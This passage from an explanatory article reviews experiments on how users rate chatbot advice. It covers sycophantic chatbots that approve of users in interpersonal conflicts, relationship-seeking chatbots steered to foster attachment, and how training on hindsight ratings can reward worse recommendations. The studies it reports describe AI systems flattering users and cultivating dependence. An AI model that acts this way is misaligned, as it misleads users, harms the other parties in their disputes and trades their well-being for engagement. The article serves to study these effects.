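| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also rated their likelihood of returning to the same adviser about 13% higher. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who got approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval.

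Judged by the user's values, the approving chatbot may have succeeded, since some people want support more than they want to make peace. The other person in the dispute would probably disagree, but a company that trains on users' ratings will never receive that person's opinion, however many ratings it collects.

Many participants also described the approving chatbot as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. In the second experiment, people rated a reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that a user has discounted the advice.

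It is harder to say how much of the effect came from flattery, because the flattering chatbot was compared with one that took the opposite side. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise, which would explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, in an experiment with 1,099 people. It found no sign that flattery in a single conversation about a conflict made users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results could be right.

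Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. Reddit users had judged the person in the imagined conflicts to be at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts in the live chats. Some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. To find out whether a chatbot gives good advice about quarrels, a researcher would need to hear from both sides.

### What one session can show

People in a laboratory say what they intend to do, but in the UK AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75% said they had followed its advice. That looks less remarkable given that about 60% of the control group, who had talked about their hobbies and picked up some advice along the way, said the same.

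Right after the session, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, a difference of 0.09 on a score that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Feelings at the end of a conversation can therefore make advice look worse as well as better, since talking about a debt or an illness may be unpleasant even when it is worth doing.

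Giving the chatbot personal information about the user helped a little. Reported advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than among people whose chatbot lacked this information. But well-being was still no higher than in the hobby group.

Random assignment lets the trial show how one 20-minute session about a problem affected participants, on average, compared with a session about hobbies. The trial can't show how the advice compares with having no conversation, because everyone talked to a chatbot. It also can't show the effect of daily use, and three weeks may be too short for career advice to produce results. Participants reported their own behaviour and mostly raised fairly ordinary problems, and a filter replaced any reply it classed as harmful before they saw it.

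### How ratings change with use

Many people use the same chatbot every day, and their opinion of it can change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with jokes, professed feelings and a personal interest in the user, and others cool and formal. The table shows how many points higher the relationship-seeking versions scored on scales from 0 to 100.

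| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 (could be due to chance) |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | 2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

A developer who asked people after one session how engaging the chatbot was would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' later advantage nearly threefold. The lift in mood also faded over the month. After four weeks, these versions had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

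Tracking whether people came back wouldn't have corrected the error. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it; a smoker, for example, may still want cigarettes but no longer enjoy them. In 23% of participants, enjoyment of the chatbot fell over the month while sadness at parting from it rose. The relationship-seeking versions caused this pattern in about one extra person in every 23. For people who showed it, wanting to continue was poor evidence that the conversations were doing them good.

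Helpfulness ratings were a better guide than enjoyment ratings to whether advice served users, because users did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful for being charming. But asking whether advice was helpful does not solve the problem, because flattery raises helpfulness ratings too.

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those who used a flattering chatbot consistently rated the conversations as more helpful than those who used a neutral one. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory, so another study should check the result before anyone relies on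 it.

A helpfulness rating seems to combine the quality of the advice with the feeling of being understood. In another of their experiments, 391 people rated these separately after a single conversation. The flattering chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for understanding and validation, but the two did not detectably differ on practical advice and new perspectives. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

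This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which the most popular adviser recommended the option that participants' values didn't seem to favour. But Park's participants were reading about invented dilemmas, and people may welcome disagreement less when they have just described their own marriage. The popular adviser also still appealed to values that participants held.

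### Is a later rating better?

The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues changed their ratings within minutes because they learned whether the product had the feature they needed. In other settings, users may never get that kind of information. A user who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying can be just as grateful to the chatbot a year later. If a patient has an operation because an adviser claimed a 99% success rate, and it goes well, the patient has no reason to suspect that the true rate was 90%.

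People may also rationalise what they have done. At the follow-up in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, participants who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its effect on how they felt higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The gap was 1.00 point in the groups that had discussed a problem and 0.98 in the group that had discussed hobbies. The ratings don't show whether people followed the better advice, whether those who were ready to change their lives both followed advice and felt better, or whether people preferred to think that their effort had been worthwhile.

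Comparing the randomly assigned groups tells a company more than looking only at satisfied users who followed the advice. On average, people who had discussed a problem rated the benefit of the advice no higher than people who had discussed hobbies. Even a comparison between groups can mislead if one chatbot has changed what its users want. The relationship-seeking versions did this by increasing users' wish for AI companionship.

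Luck is another problem, because outcome bias affects how people rate their own advisers as well as how they judge strangers. Luck hardly mattered in the simulated shop, where each product either met the requirement or didn't, but it could matter a great deal if developers used the same method to train a medical adviser.

Liang and colleagues, like many developers, trained their chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two conversations. Suppose one adviser recommends surgery to people like B, another recommends medication, and the rater sees one simulated result for each. Surgery produces a full recovery in 90 of every 100 comparisons. B values a full recovery at 100, a failed surgery at 0, and the result of medication at 95. A rater who always picks the better result will prefer the adviser who recommends surgery 90 times out of 100. The developer would then train the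 model to recommend surgery, even though it is worth 5 points less to B on average.

Scoring each result by its payoff would avoid this mistake, because surgery would average 90 and medication 95. Another solution is to show the rater many simulated results at once, such as 90 recoveries and 10 complications for surgery, before asking which adviser was better. B would then choose the one who recommended medication. With enough simulated results, a hindsight rating estimates expected value, but a real patient's rating can't because each patient experiences only one result.

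The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator wrongly put the risk of a complication at 1%, surgery would average 99, and the rater would approve of the wrong adviser no matter how many results the simulator produced. Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation stops the adviser from exploiting such an error but doesn't correct it. The developer would have to correct it by comparing the simulator's predictions with records of real operations.
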